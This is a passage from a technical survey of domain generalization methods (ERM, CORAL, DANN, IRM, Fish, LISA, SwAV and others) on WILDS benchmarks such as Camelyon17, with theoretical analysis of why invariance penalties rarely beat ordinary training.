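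Model selection also blurs the distinction between ERM and the methods that use domain labels. Even for ERM, researchers must use the labels to create a validation set from a different hospital or different cameras. On FMoW, the validation metric also uses the region labels. Koh and colleagues call this an implicit and very mild use of metadata.

The effect of model selection may be larger on Camelyon17, however. An ERM model chosen without data from a new hospital scored 65.8%, below Group DRO's 68.4% and only slightly above IRM's 64.2%, although both of those methods used the OOD validation set. Most of ERM's lead over IRM, and all of its lead over Group DRO, could therefore come from using the hospital labels to select the model. CORAL would still be behind ERM, at 59.5%.

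### Re-runs from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons have used different data or different networks, but not a fuller search for good settings. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compared the methods on four datasets from Wild-Time, a related benchmark whose domains are periods of time. ERM had the highest average score on all four, beating CORAL by 0.7 to 3.5 points. But the study followed earlier work in using a CORAL weight of 0.9 on every dataset, so the same objection about tuning applies.

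*HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) tested a very different model on Camelyon17. It used features from DINOv2, a large image model already trained on a huge collection of other images. DINOv2 was left unchanged, and only a small network was trained on its features, using DomainBed's default settings. The paper reported AUC, the probability that the model scores a random tumour patch higher than a random normal one.

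At the fifth hospital, the AUC was 98.32% for ERM, 98.25% for CORAL, 98.22% for both Group DRO and DANN, and 98.17% for IRM. The spread over five runs was 0.1 or 0.2 points for each method. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but CORAL's large deficit had almost disappeared, and so had most of the variation between runs. That deficit therefore seems to depend on the original setup, in which the networks learned everything from three hospitals' slides. The new setup also gave the methods less opportunity to affect the results, because their penalties could change only the small network, not the DINOv2 features.

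## Did later methods or unlabelled data change the result?

In the comparisons so far, models trained only on labelled examples from the training domains. But a hospital usually has many more slides than its pathologists have time to label, and a developer could use the rest to adapt a model to that hospital. The 14.5 million unlabelled examples that Sagawa and colleagues added in WILDS 2.0 make it possible to test this. In their experiments, they took these examples from the test domains wherever they could:

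| Dataset | Source of the unlabelled examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | the fifth hospital | 600,030 |
| iWildCam | 3,215 other cameras | 819,120 |
| FMoW | images from the test years | 173,208 |
| PovertyMap | the test countries | 55,275 |
| Amazon | the test users | 268,761 |

None of these examples count towards the test scores. But except on iWildCam, the models had access to unlabelled examples from the test domains, which makes the problem easier than domain generalization.

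Sagawa and colleagues also answered part of the objection about tuning. They searched for good settings separately for each method on each dataset, using the OOD validation set. On the four image datasets in the table, they used the same data augmentation for every method, including ERM. This augmentation randomly distorts the training images, for example by changing their colours or blanking out a patch.

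### Alignment with unlabelled data

In these experiments, CORAL and DANN match the features of the labelled examples to those of the unlabelled ones. On Camelyon17, this means making the fifth hospital's features resemble those of the three training hospitals taken together. The table gives each dataset's official metric on the test domains, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dataset | ERM without augmentation | ERM with augmentation | CORAL | DANN |
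|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.8% (7.2) | 82.0% (7.4) | 77.9% (6.6) | 68.4% (9.2) |
| iWildCam | 30.6 (1.1) | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) |
| FMoW | 33.7% (1.5) | 34.8% (1.5) | 34.1% (0.6) | 34.6% (1.7) |
| PovertyMap | 0.50 (0.07) | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) |
| Amazon | 54.2% (0.8) | not run | 53.3% (0.0) | 53.3% (0.0) |

Neither method beat ERM on any of the five datasets, or on the molecule dataset, the only other one where the researchers ran both. Some of the differences, including both on FMoW, are small enough to be chance. DANN scored 13.6 points below ERM on Camelyon17, and that gap, at 3.6 standard errors, is too large to be chance.

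On PovertyMap, CORAL and DANN also did much worse than ERM in countries seen during training, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.66 for ERM. The penalty therefore seems to have made the task itself harder to learn.

A study that augmented the images only for its own methods would have reported four misleading improvements over ERM. CORAL's 77.9% on Camelyon17 is 7 points higher than ERM's score in the column without augmentation. DANN also beats unaugmented ERM on iWildCam, and both methods beat it on FMoW.

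To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on photos and tested them on sketches, a standard test for such methods. DANN beat ERM on this test, so a programming error probably doesn't explain its failure on WILDS. CORAL's results are harder to interpret because it did not beat ERM on the sketches either. The researchers suggest also using labels that identify individual hospitals or cameras.

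### Self-training and pretraining

Other methods use unlabelled data without trying to match domains. In *self-training*, a model labels the unlabelled examples and then trains on its own labels. Pseudo-Label generates new labels in every minibatch. FixMatch labels a slightly distorted copy of an image and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy. Noisy Student finishes training a teacher model, then uses it to label the unlabelled images for a student model.

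SwAV is a *self-supervised pretraining* method, which trains the network without labels to assign differently distorted copies of an image to the same cluster. The researchers then fine-tune the network on the labelled images.

| Dataset | ERM with augmentation | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 82.0% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
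| FMoW | 34.8% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 37.8% | 36.3% |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | not run | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The only clear successes are Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW. SwAV's lead over ERM on Camelyon17 is 3.9 standard errors. SwAV was almost as accurate at the fifth hospital as at the training hospitals (92.3%), and its standard deviation between runs was 2.0 points, compared with 7.4 for ERM. The evidence on FMoW is weaker because Noisy Student's 3-point lead is 3.2 standard errors, which is borderline with three runs per method.

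Noisy Student and SwAV both depend on augmentation, but augmentation alone doesn't explain their success. ERM and FixMatch also used it, and FixMatch scored 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch does worse because it keeps changing its labels from the start of training, when the model is still poor.

On iWildCam, the unlabelled photos came from cameras outside the test set, and no method beat ERM. PovertyMap differs from the problems these methods were designed for because the model predicts a number instead of a class and the satellite images have more channels than ordinary photos. On Amazon, a text dataset, Pseudo-Label scored 52.3%. Further pretraining the model to fill in hidden words in unlabelled reviews gave 53.9%, about the same as ERM.

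The researchers also had the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples for three of the datasets. ERM trained with those labels scored 44.0 on iWildCam, 58.7% on FMoW and 56.4% on Amazon. On FMoW, that is 24 points more than ordinary ERM, while the best method without those labels gained 3 points.

### Newer methods without unlabelled data

Researchers also proposed new methods for the original problem, with no data from the test domains. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, compared several of them, including their own method, LISA:

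| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% (6.4) | 32.3% (1.3) | 53.8% (0.8) |
| vREx | 71.5% (8.3) | 27.2% (0.8) | 53.3% (0.0) |
| IB-IRM | 68.9% (6.1) | 28.4% (0.9) | 53.8% (0.7) |
| Fish | 74.7% (7.1) | 34.6% (0.2) | 53.3% (0.0) |
| LISA | 77.1% (6.5) | 35.5% (0.7) | 54.7% (0.0) |

The scores are from ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on the other datasets, with the same type of network for every method. The ERM scores match those that Koh and colleagues published, so they are for ERM without the augmentation used in WILDS 2.0.

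IB-IRM is a variant of IRM that also limits how much information the features carry. Neither it nor vREx, which penalizes differences in loss, does better than earlier invariance penalties did. vREx's lead on Camelyon17 is only 0.4 standard errors, and both methods are about 4 or 5 points behind ERM on FMoW. Fish and LISA, which work differently, did better.

### Fish: matching gradients

A gradient gives the direction in which changing the network's weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If the gradients of two domains point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and one step can lower the loss in both. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, proposed rewarding this agreement. With $k$ domains and $G_d$ the gradient for domain $d$, training lowers

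$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_d L_d-\gamma\,\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{d<e}G_d\cdot G_e$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the reward. Minimising this directly is expensive because it requires second derivatives, so Fish approximates it. It copies the network and updates the copy on one minibatch from each of several domains in turn. It then moves the original network's weights $\theta$ a small part of the way towards the copy's. With two domains and a small step size $\alpha$, the copy's weights end up, on average, at about

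$$\theta-\alpha(G_1+G_2)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2)$$

The term with $G_1+G_2$ is the update ordinary training would make. The last term appears because Fish computes the second gradient after taking the first step. This term pushes the weights towards values where the two gradients agree more.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their method, Fish, with artificial data. One feature predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. Each domain also has its own feature that is 97% accurate there but useless elsewhere. ERM relies mostly on these domain-specific features and scores 97% in training but 57% in a new domain, while Fish scores 93% in both.

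However, Fish doesn't always remove a feature whose relation to the label varies. In the earlier one-feature example, where the best weight was 0.8 in domain A and 0.4 in domain B, ERM chose 0.6. The gradients at that weight are $-0.4$ and $0.4$, so they point in opposite directions. But their inner product is at its minimum there, where its slope is zero, so Fish's extra term adds nothing to the update and the weight stays at 0.6.

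Fish's lead over ERM on Camelyon17 is 4.4 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which could be chance. The lead also depends on how long the network trains with ERM before switching to Fish. In a separate test, Fish reached 79.1% at the fifth hospital when it started from a network that had seen 10% of the training data, 64.6% when the network had seen 50%, and 63.5% when ERM had finished training. Shi and colleagues used an early starting point for their main result. A developer without labels from the fifth hospital might not have known to switch early.

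Shi and colleagues tested whether Fish's gain over ERM on FMoW came from the domain labels. They defined the domains by year and region together, so Fish used region information that the original baselines didn't. Fish scored 34.3%, compared with the benchmark's published ERM score of 31.7% at the time. When they grouped the images at random, Fish still scored 33.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't need the labels, and the remaining 0.9 points are within the noise.

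On PovertyMap, Fish had a correlation of 0.80 and ERM 0.78. These figures cover urban and rural areas together, so they don't show whether the benchmark's official score improved. On iWildCam, Fish scored 22.0, far below the 31.0 that Koh and colleagues reported for ERM. The gap was smaller on an older version of the dataset, where Shi and colleagues trained both methods themselves (24.2 for Fish and 25.1 for ERM). They suspect that methods like Fish struggle on iWildCam and Amazon because these datasets have so many domains.

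### LISA: mixing examples

LISA trains on blends of two examples. It combines both the inputs and the labels, using a random ratio $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=r\,x_i+(1-r)\,x_j\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=r\,y_i+(1-r)\,y_j$$

The method can choose the pairs in two ways. It can blend examples with the same label from different domains, such as two tumour patches from different hospitals. The blended patch is still labelled as tumour, but its colours match neither hospital's. Or it can blend examples with different labels from the same domain, so that recognising the domain doesn't help to predict the blended label.

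For the WILDS datasets in the table above, Yao and colleagues blended only examples with the same label. On Camelyon17 and FMoW, they got the best results when they chose these pairs without regard to domain. They suggest this is because domains and labels are only weakly associated in these datasets. Camelyon17 was designed to have balanced classes at every hospital.

LISA's gains over the published ERM scores are statistically significant, at 2.4 standard errors on Camelyon17 and 3.9 on FMoW. But LISA didn't use the domain labels on either dataset, so the gains are not evidence that those labels help. LISA is a form of data augmentation in these experiments, and the augmented ERM model in WILDS 2.0 did better than LISA on Camelyon17 (82.0%) and nearly as well on FMoW (34.8%).

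Yao and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the pairs:

| Examples blended | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 70.3% | 32.8% | 53.8% |
| any two | 71.2% | 34.2% | 53.3% |
| same label and same domain | 75.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| LISA | 77.1% | 35.5% | 54.7% |

On Camelyon17, blending patches of the same class from a single hospital gave most of the benefit. LISA's extra 1.6 points are only about half a standard error. On FMoW, blending within a domain didn't help, so combining images from different years or regions seems to matter there.

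The Amazon result is the only one of the three where LISA used the domain labels. LISA scored 54.7%, or 41 correct reviews out of 75, while ERM averaged about 40.3. But Yao and colleagues list 7,676 reviewers, which is the number in the older version of the dataset. Shi and colleagues report that ERM scored 56.0% on that version, so LISA's small lead holds only if its score and the 40.3 average come from the same version.

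Yao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the hospital from each Camelyon17 model's outputs. It was 49.4% accurate for ERM, 45.2% for LISA, 48.0% for IRM and 61.4% for vREx. The hospital was hardest to identify from LISA's outputs, and LISA detected tumours most accurately of the four, as its designers intended. But IRM detected tumours less accurately than ERM, even though the hospital was harder to identify from its outputs. vREx detected tumours slightly more accurately than ERM, even though its outputs made the hospital easiest to identify. Models whose outputs contain less information about the hospital are therefore not always better at detecting tumours at a new one.

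### Model-based domain generalization

The largest gain on Camelyon17 comes from the method in *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021), which is designed for shifts that change an image's appearance but not its correct label. The method first trains an image-translation network on the training domains. This network separates an image's content from its style and can redraw the content in another style, for example by turning a tissue patch into one with the same cells but different colours.

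They then train the classifier on the original images, with a penalty for changing its prediction when the style changes. The penalty is the average divergence $D$ between the predictions for each image and its redrawn copy. Instead of fixing the penalty weight $\lambda$ in advance, the method adjusts it after every step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(D-m)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $m$ is the divergence between predictions that the researchers will accept. The weight rises while the divergence is above $m$ and falls once it is below. Unlike CORAL, the method doesn't compare the features of different hospitals, and the classifier's training steps don't use the hospital labels.

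At the fifth hospital, this method reached 94.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, while ERM scored 73.3% (9.9). Robey and colleagues used the WILDS training settings and chose models on the OOD validation set. Their baseline scores come from an older version of the benchmark, but ERM scores about 70% on the current version too, so the version doesn't explain a gain of more than 20 points. ERM with augmentation, at 82.0%, is a better reference point and would still leave a gain of almost 13 points, though the two scores come from separate studies.

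Robey and colleagues also replaced the translation network with standard distortions, such as changes in brightness, contrast and colour. These also did well, but the learned transformations did best. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the network's ability to vary colour and brightness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this explanation.

The tests on Camelyon17 don't separate the gain due to the penalty from the gain due to more varied images. On handwritten digits with artificial colours, ERM averaged 36.7%. Adding the redrawn images to ERM's training data raised this to 48.3%, and the full method reached 68.5%, so the penalty mattered a great deal there.

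This success for invariance on WILDS shows that a penalty can help at a new hospital when it targets a specific change that doesn't affect the diagnosis. CORAL's task is harder because it relies on differences between the features of three hospitals to determine what the model should ignore. It can make those features more alike without making the model less sensitive to colour.

The main results on Camelyon17 also show that accuracy can rise without using hospital labels to train the classifier:

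| Method | Accuracy at the fifth hospital | Use of hospital labels in training | Unlabelled images from the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% | none | no |
| Fish | 74.7% | to compare gradients | no |
| LISA | 77.1% | none | no |
| ERM with augmentation | 82.0% | none | no |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | none | yes |
| SwAV | 91.4% | none | yes |
| Model-based domain generalization | 94.8% | to train the translation network | no |

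(The "none" entries leave aside the use of labels to split the data and to choose which unlabelled images to add.)

The model-based method helped much less on satellite images, with an accuracy of 52.3% on FMoW compared with 51.3% for ERM. These figures cover all regions together, so they don't show whether accuracy in Africa improved. The gain may have been smaller because changing an image's colours can imitate another hospital's dyes, but not the way a town's buildings and their uses change over several years.

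### Aligning only some of the domains

The recent re-runs, on Wild-Time and with DINOv2 features, did not overturn the earlier results for CORAL and IRM. One response has been to question whether all the domains should share the same features. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, study an idealised method that chooses features $Z$ to maximise

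$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}I(Z;D\mid Y,\,D\in\{i,j\})$$

The first term, $I(Z;Y)$, is the mutual information between the features and the label, or how much the features reveal about the label. The second term measures how much the features reveal about the domain among examples with the same label. It is zero for a pair of domains only if each class has the same distribution of features in both, so unlike CORAL, this penalty allows some classes to be more common in one domain than in another.

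Each additional domain adds pairs to the sum, and none of the new terms can be negative, so the best achievable value of the objective can only stay the same or fall. Nguyen and colleagues also show that if the features satisfy the condition exactly, adding domains can't increase the information the features carry about the label. Three hospitals form 3 pairs, while iWildCam's 243 training cameras form 29,403. The features would have to exclude any clue that works at cameras in one part of the world but not at others.

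Losing information in this way isn't always harmful, because some of what is lost may be a link between a species and a background that wouldn't hold at a new camera. The proof doesn't show how accurate the model will be in a new domain. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy rose at first as they added domains, then fell.

Their alternative divides part of the network into several *experts*, with a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. The method aligns a class between two domains mainly when the router sends that class to the same expert in both. For example, one expert could learn features shared by forest cameras and another those shared by grassland cameras, without forcing both groups to look alike.

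Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy in new domains on the DomainBed benchmarks. Their argument suggests that aligning every pair of domains would be most problematic on datasets with many domains, such as iWildCam and Amazon, but the DomainBed datasets have far fewer.

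## Why does enforcing invariance across these domains help so little?

CORAL, DANN and IRM rarely beat ordinary training, and there are at least four possible reasons. Matching features across domains can conflict with real differences in how common each class is. A dataset may have too few domains to show which features are unstable, or too few examples per domain to measure the instability. Domains may also differ in ways that a model should use, as well as in ways it should ignore. Each reason applies to some datasets and methods more than others.

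### Label shift

Suppose that 80% of the photos from camera A show deer, but only 20% of those from camera B do, and a model has to decide whether each photo shows a deer. If alignment succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution at both cameras. The classifier sees only the features, so it must predict "deer" equally often at both, for some share $p$ of the photos. At camera A, at least $|0.8-p|$ of the predictions must then be wrong, because the model predicts deer too often or too rarely by that amount. At camera B, the same reasoning gives $|p-0.2|$. The two error rates therefore satisfy

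$$e_A+e_B\;\ge\;|0.8-p|+|p-0.2|\;\ge\;0.6$$

and their average is at least 30%, whatever the value of $p$. A model that made no mistakes at camera B would be wrong on at least 60% of the photos from camera A.

In general, the two error rates add up to at least the difference between the two shares of deer. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for groups of people, as a limit on the accuracy of a classifier that must give positive predictions to both groups at the same rate. The argument also works with more than two classes. If two cameras have no species in common and 34% (the iWildCam average) of the photos at each are empty, complete alignment forces an average error of at least 33%.

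The 30% error in the deer example is a best case. To reach it, the network must represent some deer differently at the two cameras, which it could do by recognising the background. Ideally, deer would have the same features at both cameras, and so would photos without deer. But then the cameras can have the same overall distribution of features only if photos with and without deer are indistinguishable. The features would contain no information about whether a photo shows a deer, and the average error would be 50%.

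The limit is weaker when the features are only partly aligned. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the cameras in the probability of any set of feature values. The shares of "deer" predictions can then differ by up to $\delta$, so the error rates on the two cameras must add up to at least $0.6-\delta$. A model without errors therefore needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.6. With equal numbers of photos from each camera, the best possible discriminator could then identify the camera at least 80% of the time, which DANN trains the featurizer to prevent.

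Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derived a related limit for a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain:

$$e_S+e_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

$Y$ is the labels and $Z$ is the features. The distance $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions. In the deer example, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.278. If the feature distributions are identical, the two errors must add up to at least 0.139, an average of about 7%. This bound is correct but weaker than the 30% limit, which is also correct.

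*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses the Jensen–Shannon limit to argue that combining invariant features with low source error is "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Zhao and colleagues also looked for this effect by training DANN on one collection of digit images and testing it on another in which some digits were more or less common. In all four tests, accuracy on the target domain rose quickly, within ten iterations, and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source domain kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern, but the main experiment has no comparison in which the digit frequencies match, so some of the decline could be ordinary overfitting to the source images.

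CORAL can avoid the limit because it matches only means and covariances. Consider a single feature with these values:

| Photo | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.5 (80% of photos) | 2 (20% of photos) |
| No deer | −2 (20% of photos) | −0.5 (80% of photos) |

The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 at both cameras, so CORAL's penalty is zero, and the feature's sign identifies every deer correctly. But the network has to recognise the camera to produce this feature, because a deer gets a value of 0.5 at one camera and 2 at the other. It has learned no such values for a new camera. CORAL's penalty could therefore encourage a network to use the background in a new way instead of ignoring it.

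Of the five main datasets, iWildCam fits this explanation best, because its cameras photograph very different mixtures of species. Amazon may also fit. If one user gave five stars to 90% of products and another to 50%, identical features would force an average error of at least 20%. FMoW fits less well because the methods compare years, and the overall mix of categories in the dataset changed little over time.

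The iWildCam scores give the label-shift explanation mixed support. CORAL's lower macro F1 at familiar cameras is consistent with it, but among the datasets with new test domains, iWildCam is the only one where CORAL scored above ERM. Label shift should also hurt DANN more than CORAL, since DANN tries to match the whole distribution, yet in WILDS 2.0 DANN scored 4 points higher on iWildCam. The WILDS 2.0 versions of both methods matched the labelled photos as a whole to unlabelled photos from thousands of other cameras, so differences between individual cameras would have partly averaged out.

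Label shift can't explain the results on Camelyon17, where half of the patches from every hospital contain tumour and the limit is therefore zero. It can also explain little on RxRx1, because Koh and colleagues note that almost every experimental batch contains each genetic treatment once, apart from a few control treatments that appear several times. CORAL still scored below ERM on both datasets. The limit also doesn't apply to IRM, which doesn't require the features to have the same distribution in every domain.

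Alignment can also fail when the classes are balanced. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single input feature. In the source domain, the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and the upper half are positive. In the target domain, they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and the lower half are positive. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs makes both run from 0 to 1, so the distributions match. But the upper half is positive in one domain and negative in the other, so any classifier that labels a value correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other.

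On Camelyon17, the equivalent mistake would be to match normal tissue from the fifth hospital with tumours from the training hospitals. Such mismatches might be one reason DANN did so much worse than ERM there in WILDS 2.0, though we can't tell from the score alone.

### Too few domains

A penalty can remove an unstable feature only if that feature behaves differently across the training domains. With three training hospitals, a feature might happen to work at all three and fail at a new one.

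Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many domains IRM needs in a simplified setting. Their model has two groups of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the relation between *environmental* features and the label changes from domain to domain. For a label $y$ of $-1$ or $1$, the environmental features in domain $e$ are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The proportion of each class is the same in every domain, as in Camelyon17, but the two classes need not be balanced. Each domain has unlimited data, so there is no sampling noise.

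If the input is a linear function of these features and the featurizer is linear too, the result depends on the number of training domains $E$ and the number of environmental features $d_e$. The best solution to IRM's objective relies only on invariant features if and only if

$$E>d_e$$

apart from some exceptional cases. Otherwise, a solution that also uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss.

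An example with two hospitals shows why. Suppose redness and blueness are two environmental features, each with a variance of 1. At hospital A, redness has a mean of 1 in tumour patches and −1 in normal ones, while blueness has a mean of 0 in both. At hospital B, the two features swap means. A penalty could detect that each feature is unstable. But their sum has a mean of 1 in tumour patches, −1 in normal patches and a variance of 2 at both hospitals. Its distribution and best classifier are the same at both, so CORAL, DANN and IRM would not penalise it. The sum alone identifies tumours with 76% accuracy at A and B. At a new hospital where redness had a mean of −1 in tumour patches and 1 in normal ones, and blueness had a mean of 0 in both, its accuracy would be 24%.

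A suitable third hospital would reveal the problem. If tumours there are redder than normal tissue but less blue, with means of 1 and −1, the sum of redness and blueness is useless at that hospital. A different weighting, $p_1$ for redness and $p_2$ for blueness, works the same way at all three hospitals only if $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_1-p_2$ are equal, which requires both weights to be zero. Each additional domain adds one such equation, which is why the number of domains has to exceed the number of environmental features.

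By this count, training on Camelyon17's three hospitals could rule out at most two environmental features. Differences in dyes, scanners and patients could easily produce more than two. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic images to have far more environmental features than there are domains. FMoW, with 11 training years, and PovertyMap, with 13 or 14 training countries, may have the same problem.

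More domains may not be enough when the relation between features and inputs is non-linear, as it is in a deep network. The same paper describes a featurizer that uses only invariant features for inputs resembling the training data and all features for other inputs. IRM's penalty is then close to zero, because very few training examples fall outside the first group. In a sufficiently different domain, almost all inputs fall outside it, and the model behaves like ERM. The proof shows that such a featurizer exists and can look like a good solution, but leaves open whether training a real network would find it.

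*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and generalise worse than ERM, even with unlimited data. So a failure of IRMv1 isn't by itself evidence that the dataset has too few domains.

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), Dwork, Hu and Shao study how many domains any method would need to find a classifier whose error is below a chosen threshold on nearly all new domains. They assume that domains are drawn at random and that some classifier does reasonably well on all of them. The number needed depends on what they call the *domain shattering dimension*.

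A set of possible classifiers shatters two hospitals if it includes one that does well at both, one that does well only at the first, one that does well only at the second, and one that does badly at both. "Well" means an error below the threshold by at least a margin $\alpha$, and "badly" means an error above the threshold. The dimension is the largest number of domains for which every such combination is possible. When it is high, a classifier's success at some hospitals is little evidence of how it will do at the others.

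The number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension, which is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a set of classifiers can produce. For a large neural network, $d$ is too high for this limit to give a useful number of hospitals. But if the domains are all sufficiently similar, the dimension is 1. The theory therefore can't settle whether three hospitals, or thirty, would be enough for Camelyon17, because nobody can tell from the training data how similar future hospitals will be.

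The method that achieves the result picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the observed domains, without enforcing invariance. This is close to the goal of Group DRO. Group DRO's poor results on WILDS don't contradict the theorem, since the training sets may have too few domains and the algorithm only approximates this choice.

In *Rural Readiness* (2026), Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu drop the assumption that domains are drawn at random. They point out that if all the observed populations are identical and a new one is very different, a model may learn nothing useful about the new one, even from a large number of observed populations. They also show that a learner can need far fewer labelled examples if it may ignore a small fraction of the source domains. When domains are drawn at random, however, the number of domains must still grow with the shattering dimension, so more slides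 from the same three hospitals can't replace slides from other hospitals.

Alignment can also do harm when there are few training domains. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a model's features must keep all the information about those causes of the label that hold across domains. Alignment may discard some of this information without losing accuracy on the training domains. For example, if cell shape and cell spacing both identify tumours at three hospitals, a network could drop spacing and still classify every training patch correctly. It would then do badly at a hospital where the scanner blurs the shapes. The researchers conclude that, with few training domains, there is no way to verify that the remaining features will be sufficient elsewhere.

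CORAL did well at the fourth hospital in Camelyon17 and poorly at the fifth, which could be because there were too few training hospitals. But the comparison doesn't vary the number of training hospitals, so it can't separate this explanation from others. A shortage of domains probably doesn't explain IRM's failure on iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, or on OGB-MolPCBA, which has tens of thousands of groups of molecules.

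### Too few examples per domain

Datasets with many domains often have few examples in each, which can distort IRM's penalty. The usual code estimates the square of a domain's average gradient by multiplying the averages from two half-batches, and this product is biased if the domain is small.

Suppose a domain has $n$ examples with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$. Let $\bar g$ be their average and $\sigma^2$ their variance, the average squared distance from $\bar g$. Squaring the sum of the gradients gives

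$$n^2\bar g^2=\sum_i g_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}g_ig_j=n(\bar g^2+\sigma^2)+\sum_{i\ne j}g_ig_j$$

The last sum has $n(n-1)$ terms. Dividing by that number gives the average product of two different examples:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_ig_j]=\bar g^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$$

When a minibatch is sampled without replacement, no example appears in both halves. The expected value of the product of the two half-batch averages is therefore too low by $\sigma^2/(n-1)$.

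If a domain has eight examples, four with a gradient of 1 and four with a gradient of −1, the average gradient is 0 and the variance is 1, so the correct penalty is 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 have a product of 1 and 16 have a product of −1. The average product is therefore $(12-16)/28=-1/7$, which matches the formula. With $n=8$, the expected penalty is negative whenever the average gradient is smaller than about $0.38\sigma$.

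A negative penalty lowers the total loss. The network can therefore improve its objective by making the gradients within a small domain more varied, even though this does nothing to make domains agree. A larger penalty weight strengthens that incentive. (For a model that had never seen these examples, the product would be a fair estimate of the squared gradient for the domain as a whole. The difficulty arises because training uses the same few examples repeatedly.)

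The relevant $n$ is the number of examples the domain has in the training data, not the eight that appear in a minibatch. The bias therefore varies greatly between datasets:

| Domain | Examples | Downward bias | Expected penalty is negative if the average gradient is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small domain | 8 | 0.14 σ² | 0.38 σ |
| Least active training user in Amazon | 75 | 0.014 σ² | 0.12 σ |
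| Median camera in iWildCam | 194 | 0.005 σ² | 0.07 σ |
| Average training hospital in Camelyon17 | 100,812 | 0.00001 σ² | 0.003 σ |

For a typical camera, the bias that Koh and colleagues suspected on iWildCam looks small. But some cameras have only a few photos, and sampling all cameras equally gives these a disproportionate influence on the penalty. It is unclear whether that is enough to explain IRM's low scores even at familiar cameras. Retraining IRM with the bias corrected, or without the cameras that have the fewest photos, would help settle the question.

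This bias should affect OGB-MolPCBA more, because its domains have fewer than eight training molecules on average. IRM failed to learn the training data there, but so did CORAL, whose penalty doesn't have this bias. The bias therefore can't be the whole explanation. On Camelyon17 the bias is negligible, yet IRM still scored 6 points below ERM.

CORAL has a different problem with small samples, because it penalises chance differences between them. This can weaken useful features even on Camelyon17, where the hospitals have equal shares of tumour patches overall. Each minibatch contains 16 patches from each of two hospitals, and the difference between their tumour shares has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. A feature that separates tumours from normal tissue will therefore often differ between the two samples, and CORAL will penalise it.

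Experiments on other datasets suggest that this kind of noise can substantially reduce accuracy. Napoli (2026), in *Variance-reduced Domain Adaptation using Paired Sampling*, kept CORAL's penalty the same but selected the examples for each minibatch so that the difference between two domains in the minibatch was closer to their difference in the full data. One test used Spawrious, a set of dog photos whose backgrounds change between training and testing. Averaged over its six versions, accuracy was 58.6% for ERM, 62.5% for CORAL with ordinary sampling and 70.2% for CORAL with the improved sampling.

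The gain from better sampling is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But on one of the six versions, the new sampling reduced CORAL's accuracy from 58.4% to 53.7%, while ERM scored 62.6%. Napoli also gave CORAL unlabelled images from the test domain, and CORAL was already ahead of ERM on average with ordinary sampling. The experiment therefore shows that noise can lower CORAL's accuracy, but not that removing the noise would reverse the results on WILDS.

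### Domain labels that mix nuisance and signal

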